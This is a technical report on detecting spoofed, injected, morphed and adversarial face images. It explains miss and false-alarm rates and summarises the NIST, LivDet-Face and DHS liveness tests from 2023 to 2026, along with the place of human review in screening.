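# Automated screening of adversarial and spoofed face images, and the role of human review

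## Where screening happens and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software compares two face images and estimates whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and access bank accounts, and border agencies use it at automated gates. Accuracy rose steeply after neural networks became the dominant method around 2014, and Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, describe systems that now recognise people better than people do. But a match does not establish that a live person was in front of the camera or that the image was unaltered. Screening software checks for these problems separately, before or alongside the comparison.

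Automated screening matters most where nobody watches the camera. An officer at a staffed desk would probably notice a traveller holding a tablet up to the lens. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a test of 82 detectors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) trace the concern about spoofing to remote enrolment and login, where no trusted attendant supervises the capture and an attacker can show the camera almost any face.

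### From the camera to the decision

When a customer opens a bank account from home, the bank's app may ask her to photograph her identity card and then her face. Her phone captures a picture or a few seconds of video, and the app sends it to a server that belongs to the bank or one of its suppliers. A detector on the server scores how likely the image is to be an attack. Some phones can do part of this screening themselves, using near-infrared light or flashes from the screen, but a server often has only the picture to analyze.

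Face comparison happens after screening or at the same time. Jain and colleagues describe a feature extractor that reduces the face to a compact set of numbers, designed to be similar for images of the same person and different for images of different people. A matcher then compares the numbers from the selfie with those from the identity card. A similarity above a threshold counts as a match. If the woman passes both screening and comparison, the account opens. Otherwise the app asks her to try again, turns her away, or passes her case to a member of staff.

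In some countries, passport applicants supply their own photograph, as a print or an upload, so the agency never controls the camera. Many application processes for identity documents lack trusted capture, according to ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), an international testing standard. The passport office may screen the photo when it arrives, but the most important comparison happens months or years later, when a border gate compares the traveller's live face with the photo in the passport.

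### Four deceptions

The simplest deceptions happen in front of the camera. Someone trying to get into the woman's account can hold up a printed photo of her, play a video of her on a tablet, or wear a silicone mask of her face. These are all presentation attacks, as is wearing make-up to mislead the system.

An injection attack submits a face image without presenting it to the camera. The attacker either runs a virtual camera, a program that plays a prepared file but that the phone or computer treats as a camera, or replaces the data on its way to the server. Ngan and colleagues are particularly concerned about personal devices, because software cannot readily tell a virtual camera from a physical one. Effective screening may have pushed attackers toward injection. Kévin Carta, director of the testing firm CLR Labs, explains in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack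 standard* that the best liveness checks easily spot a screen held to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

People usually submit morphs with passport applications. Two people blend their portraits into one photo, and one of them applies with it. If the passport office prints the photo in a passport, both can travel on it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guide for agencies that want to deploy morph detection, calls such a document "fraudulently obtained genuine". The passport is real and only the photo is false. Making a morph takes a phone app and little skill. It works best when the two people are of the same sex and race and about the same age, since each must be able to claim that the photo shows them alone.

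Adversarial examples are images that an attacker computes so that the recognition model gets them wrong. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, state the problem as a search. Start from a picture x that the model F correctly labels as person l. Find the picture x′ closest to x that the model labels as somebody else:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to F(x) = l, F(x′) = l′, and l′ ≠ l.

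The difference between x and x′ can be too small for a person to see. Attackers mostly make the change digitally and must then get the file into the system by upload or injection. Some instead compute a pattern that works on a physical face, which the camera captures as it would a mask.

A single attempt can fall into two of these categories, because "presentation" and "injection" describe how an image enters the system, while "morph" and "adversarial example" describe what is wrong with the image. Ngan and Grother give the example of a remote applicant who prints a morph and holds it up to the camera. A detector that looks for the edge of the paper might catch that attempt, but it would not catch the same morph uploaded as a file.

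### Why a good matcher lets them through

The matcher decides whether two images show the same person. A printed photo of the account holder does show her, so a more accurate matcher will accept it more reliably. The same is true of injected video of her.

Morphs can pass because a usable matcher has to accept pairs that score well short of a perfect match. Faces age over the ten-year life of a passport, and a phone selfie is a poorer image than a studio portrait. A morph compared with one of its two contributors tends to score between a normal same-person pair and a pair of strangers. Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality also lower the scores of genuine pairs. An agency that raised its match threshold far enough to reject morphs would therefore start to reject travellers with old photos.

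Adversarial examples exploit the matcher directly. The attacker calculates how to change the image using the model itself or, without access to it, a substitute model. A substitute can work because an example that fools one model often fools another. Vakhshiteh and colleagues conclude that better recognition accuracy alone is not enough, which seems right for all four deceptions.

### Impersonation and evasion

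Attackers attempt either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, the attacker tries to pass as a particular other person, for instance to get into that person's bank account. In evasion, the attacker tries not to be recognised as themselves, perhaps because a casino has banned them, a border agency has them on a watchlist, or they want to enrol a second time under a new name. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the main standard for testing liveness checks, calls the two kinds of attacker "impostor" and "concealer", and writers on adversarial examples often call evasion "dodging". The standard also includes an unusual case of concealment in which the attacker wants to be rejected, such as when someone being forced to unlock a phone hides their own features so that it stays locked.

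Evasion is easier than impersonation for someone computing an adversarial example, because any wrong answer will do, whereas impersonation requires a particular one. In practice, the two goals overlap. A person who looks enough like someone else no longer looks like themselves, and a wanted man who travels on an accomplice's morphed passport passes as the accomplice and keeps his own name out of the check.

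### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can accept an attack as genuine, which is a miss, or flag a genuine input as an attack, which is a false alarm. The two rates are fractions with different denominators:

- miss rate = attacks accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks
- false alarm rate = genuine inputs flagged as attacks ÷ all genuine inputs

Neither fraction depends on how common attacks are, but the probability that a flag is correct depends heavily on it. Tests of presentation attack detection (PAD) call the two rates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), where "bona fide" means genuine. For morphs, the 2025 standard calls the miss rate MACER, short for "morphing attack classification error rate", and the false alarm rate BSCER, which replaces "presentation" in the PAD name with "sample".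 Older morph tests use the PAD names. The PAD standard doesn't cover injection attacks. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, does, and an international one is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

An invented example shows how the error rates change with the threshold. Suppose a detector scores each selfie from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack), the scale NIST uses, and flags any that score above the threshold. Ten genuine selfies score −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Five attacks score −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

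| Threshold | Genuine selfies flagged | False alarm rate | Attacks accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.0 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the most convincing attack, at −0.2, scores lower than three of the genuine selfies. Moving the threshold only shifts harm between genuine users who are wrongly rejected and the victims of attacks that get through. To lower both error rates at once, a developer has to build a detector that better separates attacks from genuine selfies.

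A miss rate can't be judged without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every input has a miss rate of zero. To compare detectors, a tester has to hold one rate fixed and report the other, usually the miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate. The tester sets the threshold so that one in a hundred genuine images scores above it, then counts the attacks that score below it. This takes many genuine images. With ten selfies, the false alarm rate can only move in steps of 10%. NIST's 2023 collection held 21,218 genuine stills, so a 1% rate corresponds to about 212 of them.

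Ngan and colleagues fix false alarms at 1% and measure misses because they have an airport gate in mind. Nearly everyone who walks up to the gate is a legitimate traveller, each false alarm takes an officer's time or a second attempt, and the operator can handle only so many. For access to a bank account, where a single miss may be expensive and a customer can put up with another try, they suggest fixing misses at 1% and measuring false alarms instead.

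*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors using only the suspect photo, known as single-image morph detection (S-MAD), generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag one legitimate photo in a hundred. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that by May 2026 one of the leading differential detectors (D-MAD), which also use a trusted live photo, caught roughly 72% of morphs at the same false alarm rate. That is a large improvement, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the second photo makes the task easier.

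False alarms also add up across successive checks. A gate that already turns away some genuine travellers because the matcher fails to recognise them will turn away more once a morph detector is added. Ngan and Grother mention that an operator might compensate by loosening the matcher slightly and accepting that a few more ordinary impostors will get through.

### Attacks that the test did not include

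If a detector misses 2% of attacks in a careful test, a bank has little reason to expect that it will miss about 2% of the attacks it meets in use. When a laboratory measures how well a matcher tells people apart, it can recruit volunteers who resemble the bank's customers, and adding more volunteers should not change the result much. There is no comparable population of attacks to sample, because attackers invent new materials and methods and choose whichever works. The ISO/IEC PAD standard therefore warns that error rates measured on one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to hold for another.

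The standard gives an example in which a laboratory tries ten kinds of attack on two systems. The first system detects 90% of the attacks overall, catching every instance of nine kinds and no instance of the tenth. The second detects 85% of each kind. The first has the better average but is probably the worse choice, because anyone who learns about the tenth kind can get in every time. If something else keeps the tenth kind out, the first system becomes the better choice. The standard therefore defines APCER separately for each kind of attack. It also defines a measure that takes the highest APCER among the kinds that an attacker of given skill and resources could carry out. Even then, a tester with more practice at making masks may get a different number from the same system.

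In NIST's 2020 test of morph detection, a detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of morphs in one set of images at a 1% false alarm rate, while nearly all the others missed over 88%. The same university had developed the technique used to make those morphs. Five years later, Ngan and Grother still describe the accuracy of single-image detectors on unfamiliar types of morph as often very poor. They find differential detectors more consistent because these compare identities and depend less on the traces left by a particular blending program.

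False alarm rates should carry over somewhat better, since a bank can run the detector on photos of its own genuine customers and count the false alarms. But the rates vary with the images. The 2020 test found that a threshold set for high-resolution photos produced more false alarms on low-resolution ones.

### Where a person can stand

A person can supervise the capture. The applicant goes to a town hall or post office, where a trained member of staff takes the photo and sends it straight to the agency. This deals with the tablet and the mask, and also with the morph, because the applicant no longer supplies the file. Ngan and Grother rank keeping morphs out at this stage among the most effective defences. It requires travel and staff time, but may save some work later, since a border gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to photograph applicants in person.

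If nobody watches the capture, a person can review every case afterwards. Once the image has arrived, this is the only routine arrangement that gives a reviewer a chance to catch an attack the software missed. It also costs the most per application.

Reviewing only flagged cases takes less work, and Ngan and Grother describe how a passport agency might do it. The agency would count how many flagged photos its team can investigate in a day, then raise the threshold until the false alarms fit within that number. The reviewer looks for smudges around the iris and nostrils, checks the file's metadata for the name of a morphing program, compares moles, scars and ears with earlier photos, and may ask for a fresh photo under supervision. The reviewer never sees attacks that the detector misses, such as the one that gets through at a threshold of 0.0 in the table above. Review can still reduce misses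 indirectly, by making the extra false alarms from a lower threshold manageable. At −0.4 the detector flags all five attacks along with four genuine selfies. A reviewer who sorted those nine cases perfectly would leave no errors, but a careless one would release attacks that the detector had caught.

A human reviewer can also hear appeals from people the system has rejected. Appeals correct only false alarms, because an attacker who got through has no reason to appeal. Sending a flagged remote applicant to an office for an in-person photo can also correct a false alarm, if the applicant can reach the office.

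Finally, the process may involve no person at all. A sealed photo booth can send encrypted pictures directly to the agency, or a secured phone app can run its own detectors for presentation and injection attacks. Ngan and Grother trust such unattended capture less than a supervised photo because attacks on it can succeed. But it scales most easily, and the pressure to adopt it grows as the software improves. Where a person still improves the outcome depends largely on how people's miss and false alarm rates compare with the software's on the same images, and on whether people and software make the same mistakes.

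## Detecting photos, screens and masks from the image alone: the NIST test of 2023

Passive PAD software analyzes an existing picture or short video and requires no action from the user. A bank's server can run it on any selfie, and a passport office can run it on a portrait taken in a shop with an ordinary camera. NIST's 2023 test compared 82 such detectors on the same images. The test is still a useful baseline, but detectors have changed a good deal since.

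### From a cropped face to a score

Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, describe a simple detector whose steps are easy to follow. A program finds the face and crops the picture to a square around it, usually 224 pixels on a side. For a video, it does this for up to 20 evenly spaced frames. An encoder, which is a neural network that its makers have already trained on a huge collection of general images, turns the crop into a list of roughly a thousand numbers, h. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability that the face is genuine:

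z = w·h + b, and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The developer finds the weights w and the constant b by training the software on thousands of pictures labelled 1 for genuine or 0 for attack. Training repeatedly adjusts w and b to move p closer to the label, so the developer does not write rules describing what a printed photo looks like. The developer then picks a threshold using pictures held back from training.

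Copies of a face leave physical traces that a trained model can detect. Printers lay down dots of ink, which gives skin the wrong texture. A camera pointed at a screen may record moiré, the wavy bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid overlaps with the sensor's. Glass and glossy paper reflect light differently from skin, and a flat print has no depth. The edge of the paper or the fingers holding it may be in view. In a video, a living person's skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat.

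*Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors built around several of these traces. One estimates depth from the colour picture and separates mirror-like reflections from scattered light. Another has modules for prints, screens, moiré, masks and suspicious surroundings. A team from West Virginia University estimated the heart rate in each video and treated 40 to 100 beats per minute as genuine. For still pictures, the same team trained a network to reconstruct only genuine faces, then flagged any picture it reconstructed badly. In principle, this approach needs no examples of attacks.

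Cropping stops the classifier from relying on the background, but it also discards the tablet's frame and the attacker's hands. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) examines an attack that exploits this, in which the attacker wears a shirt printed with a face and hides their real one. The proposed defence uses the full picture to check whether the face is where it should be on the body. Pictures that pass go to an ordinary detector that works on the crop.

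### What the 82 algorithms caught

Ngan and colleagues accepted up to two algorithms from each developer in January and February 2023, and 45 developers took part. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting evasion as well. The test used about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations that the developers had never seen. The attacks were of nine publicly documented types, but NIST did not tell developers which types it had chosen, because real attackers don't disclose their methods. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well.

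The table gives the lowest miss rate that any single algorithm achieved on still images at a 1% false alarm rate. It also gives the miss rate when NIST combined four algorithms.

| Attack type | Impersonation, best single | Impersonation, four combined | Evasion, best single | Evasion, four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| 2 (undisclosed) | not tested | not tested | 12% | 1% |
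| 3 (flexible silicone mask) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| 5 (undisclosed) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 4% |
| 6 (protective face mask) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 8 (print or screen) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 (the same, zoomed in) | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| 9 (undisclosed) | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 0.3% |

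Four algorithms caught every print and screen in the impersonation test when the frame and hands were usually visible. NIST then zoomed in on the same 1,417 pictures until they showed only the face and the area right around it. The best miss rate rose only from 0 to 0.5%, but the tenth-best rose from 0.8% to about 6%. Many detectors evidently relied on the frame or the hands, which an attacker can hide by moving a tablet closer to the camera.

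The "best single" columns overstate how well any one product performs, because the best algorithm differs from row to row and a bank usually buys only one. An algorithm from the company ID R&D caught every visible print and screen but missed 42% of type 4 attacks and 42% of type 7 attacks. The typical algorithm also did far worse than the best ones. For type 1 impersonation attacks, just over half of the 82 algorithms missed about 90% or more at the 1% false alarm rate.

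The type 4 results are the most troubling. NIST used the same 619 images for both tasks, so the jump from 13% to 62% can't come from harder images. CyberLink's algorithm, the best at type 4 impersonation, missed 13% with its impersonation function and 63% with its evasion function. Ngan and colleagues think developers may have aimed each function at particular kinds of attack. A casino that bought a detector because of its impersonation results could find it much worse at detecting evasion.

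The ranking also depends on whether the operator fixes the false alarm rate or the miss rate. One iProov algorithm failed to process 1.6% of genuine images, and NIST counts such failures as flags. No threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 1%, so it came joint last for type 1 when algorithms were compared at that rate. When the miss rate was fixed at 1% instead, it came first, flagging 6.9% of genuine images. For type 4, the best algorithm at a 1% miss rate flagged 20% of genuine images, which would leave a bank with many genuine customers to turn away or review by hand.

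### Adding scores together

NIST combined detectors with the sum rule. Each of the four algorithms scores the same picture, and the combined score is the total:

combined score = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

Adding scores helps when detectors err on different pictures, since a confident correct score can outweigh a mistaken one. In an invented example, a mask scores −0.2 on one detector and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on the others. The first detector alone might accept it, but the total of 1.2 is clearly on the attack side. A genuine selfie that scores 0.4 on one detector and about −0.8 on each of the other three totals about −2.0 and passes.

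The combination cut misses in type 1 impersonation from 7% to 0.4%. It equalled or beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category, but in evasion it did worse on type 5 and on zoomed prints and screens. Kakao Brain's algorithm caught every type 5 evasion attack on its own, but two of the algorithms combined with it missed 34% and 82%, and their scores lowered the combined score.

These gains may be slightly overstated, because NIST chose the four algorithms after seeing which ones did well. The combination is also slow. Based on the median times NIST measured on a server, the four impersonation algorithms would take about 11 seconds per image if run one after another, or nearly four seconds in parallel. The result is still relevant to human review, because a reviewer's judgement is in effect one more score to combine.

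The rule for combining scores also matters. The detector with separate modules for prints, screens and masks used the highest score from any module, so one high score was enough to flag an image. In LivDet-Face 2024, it missed 2.8% of attacks but flagged 48% of genuine images. Its developers blamed this rule for the false alarms.

### Video, demographic groups and the limits of the test

For 747 of its recordings, NIST had both a video and a still from the same session. Some algorithms did better with the video, and others did worse. Kakao Brain's algorithm missed 11% of evasion attacks in stills and 4% in videos, while Aware's missed 68% in stills and 81% in videos. Kakao Brain's impersonation function also did worse with video, missing 4% of attacks compared with 1% in stills, but that comparison included only 79 attacks, so the difference amounts to two or three videos. A buyer would have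 to test whether video helps a particular detector.

NIST also made a first check for demographic differences. It set each algorithm's threshold so that about 3% of white men were falsely flagged, then applied that threshold to five other groups defined by race and sex. False alarm rates differed between groups, but no group fared worse across the algorithms as a whole. The check covered only false alarms, not misses, and the smallest group, Asian men, had 665 images, which would produce only about 20 false alarms at a 3% rate.

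The test did not include injection attacks, active PAD, live capture, or phones and cameras with infrared, depth or other special sensors. The pictures came from colour cameras in fixed positions, and each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression near the middle of the frame. Customers taking selfies at home will often produce worse pictures.

### LivDet-Face 2024 and a threshold fixed in advance

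NIST set each algorithm's threshold using the scores from the test itself. The organisers of LivDet-Face 2024 instead announced beforehand that a score below 50 out of 100 would count as an attack, and they supplied no official training data. This was harder, because each team had to make its scores fall on the right side of 50 for people and cameras it had never seen. The image test used 2,235 genuine pictures and 15,277 attacks of nine types, including bobblehead models and faces projected onto blank masks.

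| Image entry | Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous winner | undisclosed | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| IDLiveFace | several networks on differently processed copies | 0.5% | 10.6% |
| WVU (best version) | reconstruction of genuine faces | 0.9% | 18.9% |
| Aeminium | separate modules, highest score wins | 2.8% | 48.2% |
| HDA-IDVC | classifier for five attack classes | 2.0% | 63.0% |
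| Hummingbirds.ai | depth and reflections | 41.6% | 59.7% |
| UNLJ-FRI-FE | classifier trained on one mask dataset | 5.2% | 98.3% |

The competition ranked entries by average error, which is the mean of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The top two scored 4.9% and 5.5%, but they made different kinds of errors. The winner missed 35% of faces projected onto a flat surface and 13% of prints. The runner-up, IDLiveFace, missed no projections and only 2.4% of prints, but it would send a bank's reviewers about eight times as many genuine customers. IDLiveFace comes from ID R&D, whose 2023 entries had caught all of NIST's visible prints and screens at a 1% false alarm rate.

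Igene and colleagues suggest that some of the false alarms occurred because the software failed to find a face or rejected the picture for its quality, which the rules counted as errors. Training data was another problem. The Slovenian team behind UNLJ-FRI-FE trained its detector on videos of 17 people, and it rejected nearly everybody.

A separate category for complete devices had one entry, a Dermalog camera with a thermal sensor. It accepted all 33 genuine presentations but missed three of ten high-quality masks. The organisers attribute those misses to the masks having been warmed to body temperature, so an attacker who knows what the sensor measures can still fool special hardware.

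### Cameras and attacks absent from training

Training favours any feature that separates the genuine pictures from the attacks, whether or not it has anything to do with spoofing. If every attack in the training set was filmed from one tablet in one room, weights that respond to the tablet's bluish tint reduce the training error just as well as weights that respond to moiré. A detector that relies on the tint can then miss an attack that uses a different tablet without it.

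Researchers measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar pictures by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. Lorenz and colleagues did this with four public datasets of prints and screen replays, and reported average error, where random guessing gives 50%. DeepPixBiS, a compact detector that learns to label every patch of a face as genuine or fake, made no errors on new pictures from its training dataset. On the other three datasets, its average error was between 47% and 61%. InternViT-6B, the strongest of the 24 general-purpose encoders in the study, averaged 1.6% error when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 32% when they came from different ones.

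Part of that collapse may come from the choice of threshold. If a new camera raises every score, a detector can still rank attacks above genuine faces but put nearly all the images on the same side of a threshold chosen for the old camera. A bank could fix this by resetting the threshold with its own customers' selfies, but that wouldn't help if the detector no longer ranked the images correctly. Average error at a single threshold doesn't distinguish the two failures.

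Commercial detectors also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine detectors that vendors had set to a 1% false alarm rate. Seven kept false alarms below 3% on all three test phones in office light, but only one did so in dim light.

A new kind of attack is harder to prepare for than a new camera. A silicone mask has no paper edge or pixel grid, so a detector that responds only to those traces will accept it as a real face. Researchers test for this by leaving one attack type out of training. *CPG-PAD* (2026), for example, trains its detector on thirteen of the fourteen attack types in a dataset, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each type.

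### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Errors on unfamiliar datasets have fallen steeply when developers train detectors on more than one source. One common test trains a detector on two of the four public datasets and measures its average error on the other two. *CPG-PAD* reports an average error of 24% for a leading method from 2020, 5.6% for one from 2024, and 2.5% for its new detector, which uses written concepts to guide a model of images and text.

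*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an average error of 3.7% across the four datasets. Its new training objectives seem to have helped little, since ordinary classification training reached 4.0%. On attack types absent from training, the detector's error averaged 3.4% but varied widely by type. It was 0.19% for seven types, including silicone masks and prints. If the test used all fourteen types in the dataset, the other seven must have averaged about 6.5%.

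Lorenz and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and deliberately left the encoders unchanged, so the very high errors they found don't show the limit of current software. However, the four datasets date from 2012 to 2017 and contain only prints and screen replays, and researchers have been designing detectors against them for years. A 2.5% error on these datasets is therefore little evidence of how well software would detect a good mask.

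Extra sensors help with some unfamiliar attacks. *FMA-Net* (2026), a detector that combines several kinds of sensor data, had an average error of 0.4% on flexible masks and zero on prints when each type was left out of its training. Its error was higher on screen replays tested the same way. Most people's selfies reach the bank as ordinary colour images, though, so such results don't carry over to passive software on a server.

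Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, are another option for detecting attacks. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave 16 of these models one face image at a time and asked for a score from 0 (attack) to 1 (genuine). Without special training, the best model had an average error of 31% across four datasets, and several did no better than chance. Results also depended heavily on the dataset. InternVL3-8B, for example, had an error of 9% on one and 47% on another.

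The team then trained that model further on questions and answers about genuine and fake faces, using pictures from a single dataset. Its average error fell from 31% to 14%. The error was 3% on the dataset that supplied the training pictures and 27% on the hardest of the others. When the team discarded the language part and adapted only an image encoder, the error fell to 0.4% on familiar datasets but was 20% on unfamiliar ones. All 16 language models had publicly available weights and were small (2 to 13 billion parameters), so the study doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

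The third edition of LivDet-Face, held in 2026, provides more recent results on attacks that developers could not train against. According to Incode (2026), which won the video category, eleven teams submitted 19 image and 11 video algorithms, and the organisers tested them on ten attack types. Incode's entry had an average error of 4.7%, and the next team's had 8.9%. The 2024 video winner's error was 4.1%, but the newer contest added a mask with realistic skin-tone make-up, so the two results don't show that detectors got worse. Incode's announcement doesn't report misses and false alarms separately, and a bank would need both rates before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

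Test designers keep adding attacks. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) contributes a dataset of thin fabric masks. *UniAttackData+* describes a challenge that combined 14 physical attacks with 40 digital ones in 679,097 videos and required developers to build one detector for both.

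## Liveness checks on phones with live volunteers: the US government tests of 2024 to 2026

A laboratory can test passive PAD on stored pictures, but testing an active check requires a person holding the phone, because the app has to record how the face responds. Since 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of such tests at the Maryland Test Facility. Volunteers tried to pass the checks as themselves, and testers attacked the same systems with photos, screens and masks.

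### What an active check demands of an attacker

ISO does not define "active" PAD. As Schuckers (2025) points out, ISO's PAD standard distinguishes voluntary challenges, in which the user does something on request, from involuntary ones, in which the device changes something and the face or eye responds by itself. Companies use the term "active" loosely. According to its announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), Identy.io entered the 2025 test with an "active" system that asks for no gestures. DHS counted a system as active if it dealt with a live user during the capture.

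The oldest kind of voluntary challenge is a requested movement, such as a blink, a smile or a turn of the head. A plain printed photo fails at once, so the attacker needs a video of the victim making the right movement at the right moment. If the app picks movements at random, a single recording will rarely match. There are simpler ways round the check, though. *PAD Testing Methodology*, published by FaceTec, which sells liveness checks, includes photos with the eyes, nose or mouth cut out. An attacker can hold one in front of a real face and blink through the holes. An attacker in a good mask can also turn their head when asked.

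A coloured-light check requires no deliberate response from the user. The app flashes a random sequence of colours on the phone's screen and checks that the same colours appear on the face in the same order. An old video shows the wrong colours. A print reflects the flashes evenly, whereas a real nose and cheeks reflect them at different angles. A tablet adds its own light and glare from its glass. A mask has roughly the right shape, so the software must also detect that silicone reflects light differently from skin. Bright sunlight can make the flashes undetectable.

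Other apps ask the user to bring the phone closer, then check for the change in perspective. Suppose the tip of the nose is 10 cm nearer to the camera than the ears. With the ears 50 cm away, the camera magnifies the nose 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 times as much as the ears. At 25 cm the ratio is 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.67. Every part of a flat photo held squarely to the camera is at about the same distance, so its proportions hardly change as the phone approaches. An attacker therefore needs a solid object, or a video whose perspective changes in step with the phone's movement.

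A depth sensor measures shape directly, which rules out flat prints and screens but not masks. According to Schuckers, Apple's version projects a device-specific pattern and captures flat images and depth maps in a random order. A recording made on another phone therefore shouldn't match. Many phones lack a depth sensor, so a bank that wants to serve all its customers can't depend on one.

### The 2024 demonstration

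For its first round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), DHS selected six active and 15 passive systems, which it considered broadly representative of the state of the art. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, 661 volunteers took part, and DHS tested each active system on an iPhone and an Android phone. The testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks in three classes of increasing sophistication (A to C).

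DHS wanted systems that caused genuine users little trouble. It set a target false alarm rate of 1% and required both the false alarm rate and the miss rate to stay below 3%. A system's failure to give an answer counted as a false alarm if the user was genuine, but not as a miss if it was an attack. An active check also had to take less than 30 seconds and satisfy more than 90% of users.

No active system met the false alarm limit. Across the twelve combinations of system and phone, false alarm rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. The systems did better against attacks, and two of the six systems caught every attack. Ten of the twelve combinations met the limit for class A attacks, but only six did so for classes B and C.

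Older people had more trouble with the active checks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives error rates of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. The gap was statistically significant in ten of the twelve combinations, but DHS found no consistent difference by gender, race or skin tone. Few of the passive systems showed significant demographic differences. This suggests the difficulty came more from following the instructions or holding the phone than from how the software assessed older faces.

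The passive systems looked much easier to use than the active ones, but the comparison was biased in favor of passive PAD. The median passive system rejected no genuine users, although the worst accepted only 62% of them. Two passive systems caught every attack. However, staff had supervised the capture of the pictures for the passive tests in good light, and an active system's false alarm rate also includes users who turned their head the wrong way or ran out of time.

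Howard and colleagues, whose laboratory ran the tests for DHS, later measured how much the supervision helps. They had 634 volunteers follow on-screen instructions while an app took the picture automatically. Only four of nine passive systems kept false alarms below 3% on all three phones, compared with seven when staff guided the capture. In the team's statistical model, a typical system has a false alarm rate of 1.4% with staff and office lighting, 2.8% with self-capture, and 5.4% with staff but almost no light. The light in the self-capture sessions was also warmer and came more from the front, so the app may not have caused the whole increase.

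The phone mattered almost as much as the vendor. In low light, one system flagged 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The study measured only false alarms, but Howard and colleagues warn that an operator who gets so many complaints may loosen the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks even in good light.

### The 2025 rally

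Liveness results from the second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), came out in early 2026. DHS based its benchmarks on systems' 2024 results, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally*. For each measure, DHS set a threshold that a good system should meet and a more demanding goal. The false alarm threshold was 5%, looser than the previous year's 3% limit.

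Twelve passive and six active systems took part. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the false alarm threshold but only one, PAD-P9, met the threshold for misses. PAD-P9 missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged under 0.5% of genuine users, and took 2.3 seconds. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* reports that in the worst combinations of phone and attack, several passive systems missed 80% or more of attacks, and one missed every attack. According to Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, DHS said at a September 2026 webinar that the median liveness system passed 96% of genuine users but caught only 53% of attempts using the most successful attack.

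One active system, PAD-A5, met every threshold. It missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. Both error rates would have exceeded the 2024 limits. PAD-A2 missed no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit. It took about 18 seconds, and 96.3% of users were satisfied with it, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

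DHS publishes results under aliases, and companies decide whether to reveal which alias is theirs. The aliases changed between rounds, so "P9" was ID R&D in 2024 and Paravision in 2025. This table gives the results that companies have claimed.

| Round | Alias | Company | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A1 (active) | Idemia | 0% | 3.5% or more |
| 2024 | P8 (passive) | Paravision | 3.3% | 0.3% |
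| 2024 | P9 (passive) | ID R&D | 0% | 8.5% |
| 2025 | A2 (active) | Identy.io | 0% | 6% |
| 2025 | A5 (active) | Idemia | 3.3% | 4.8% |
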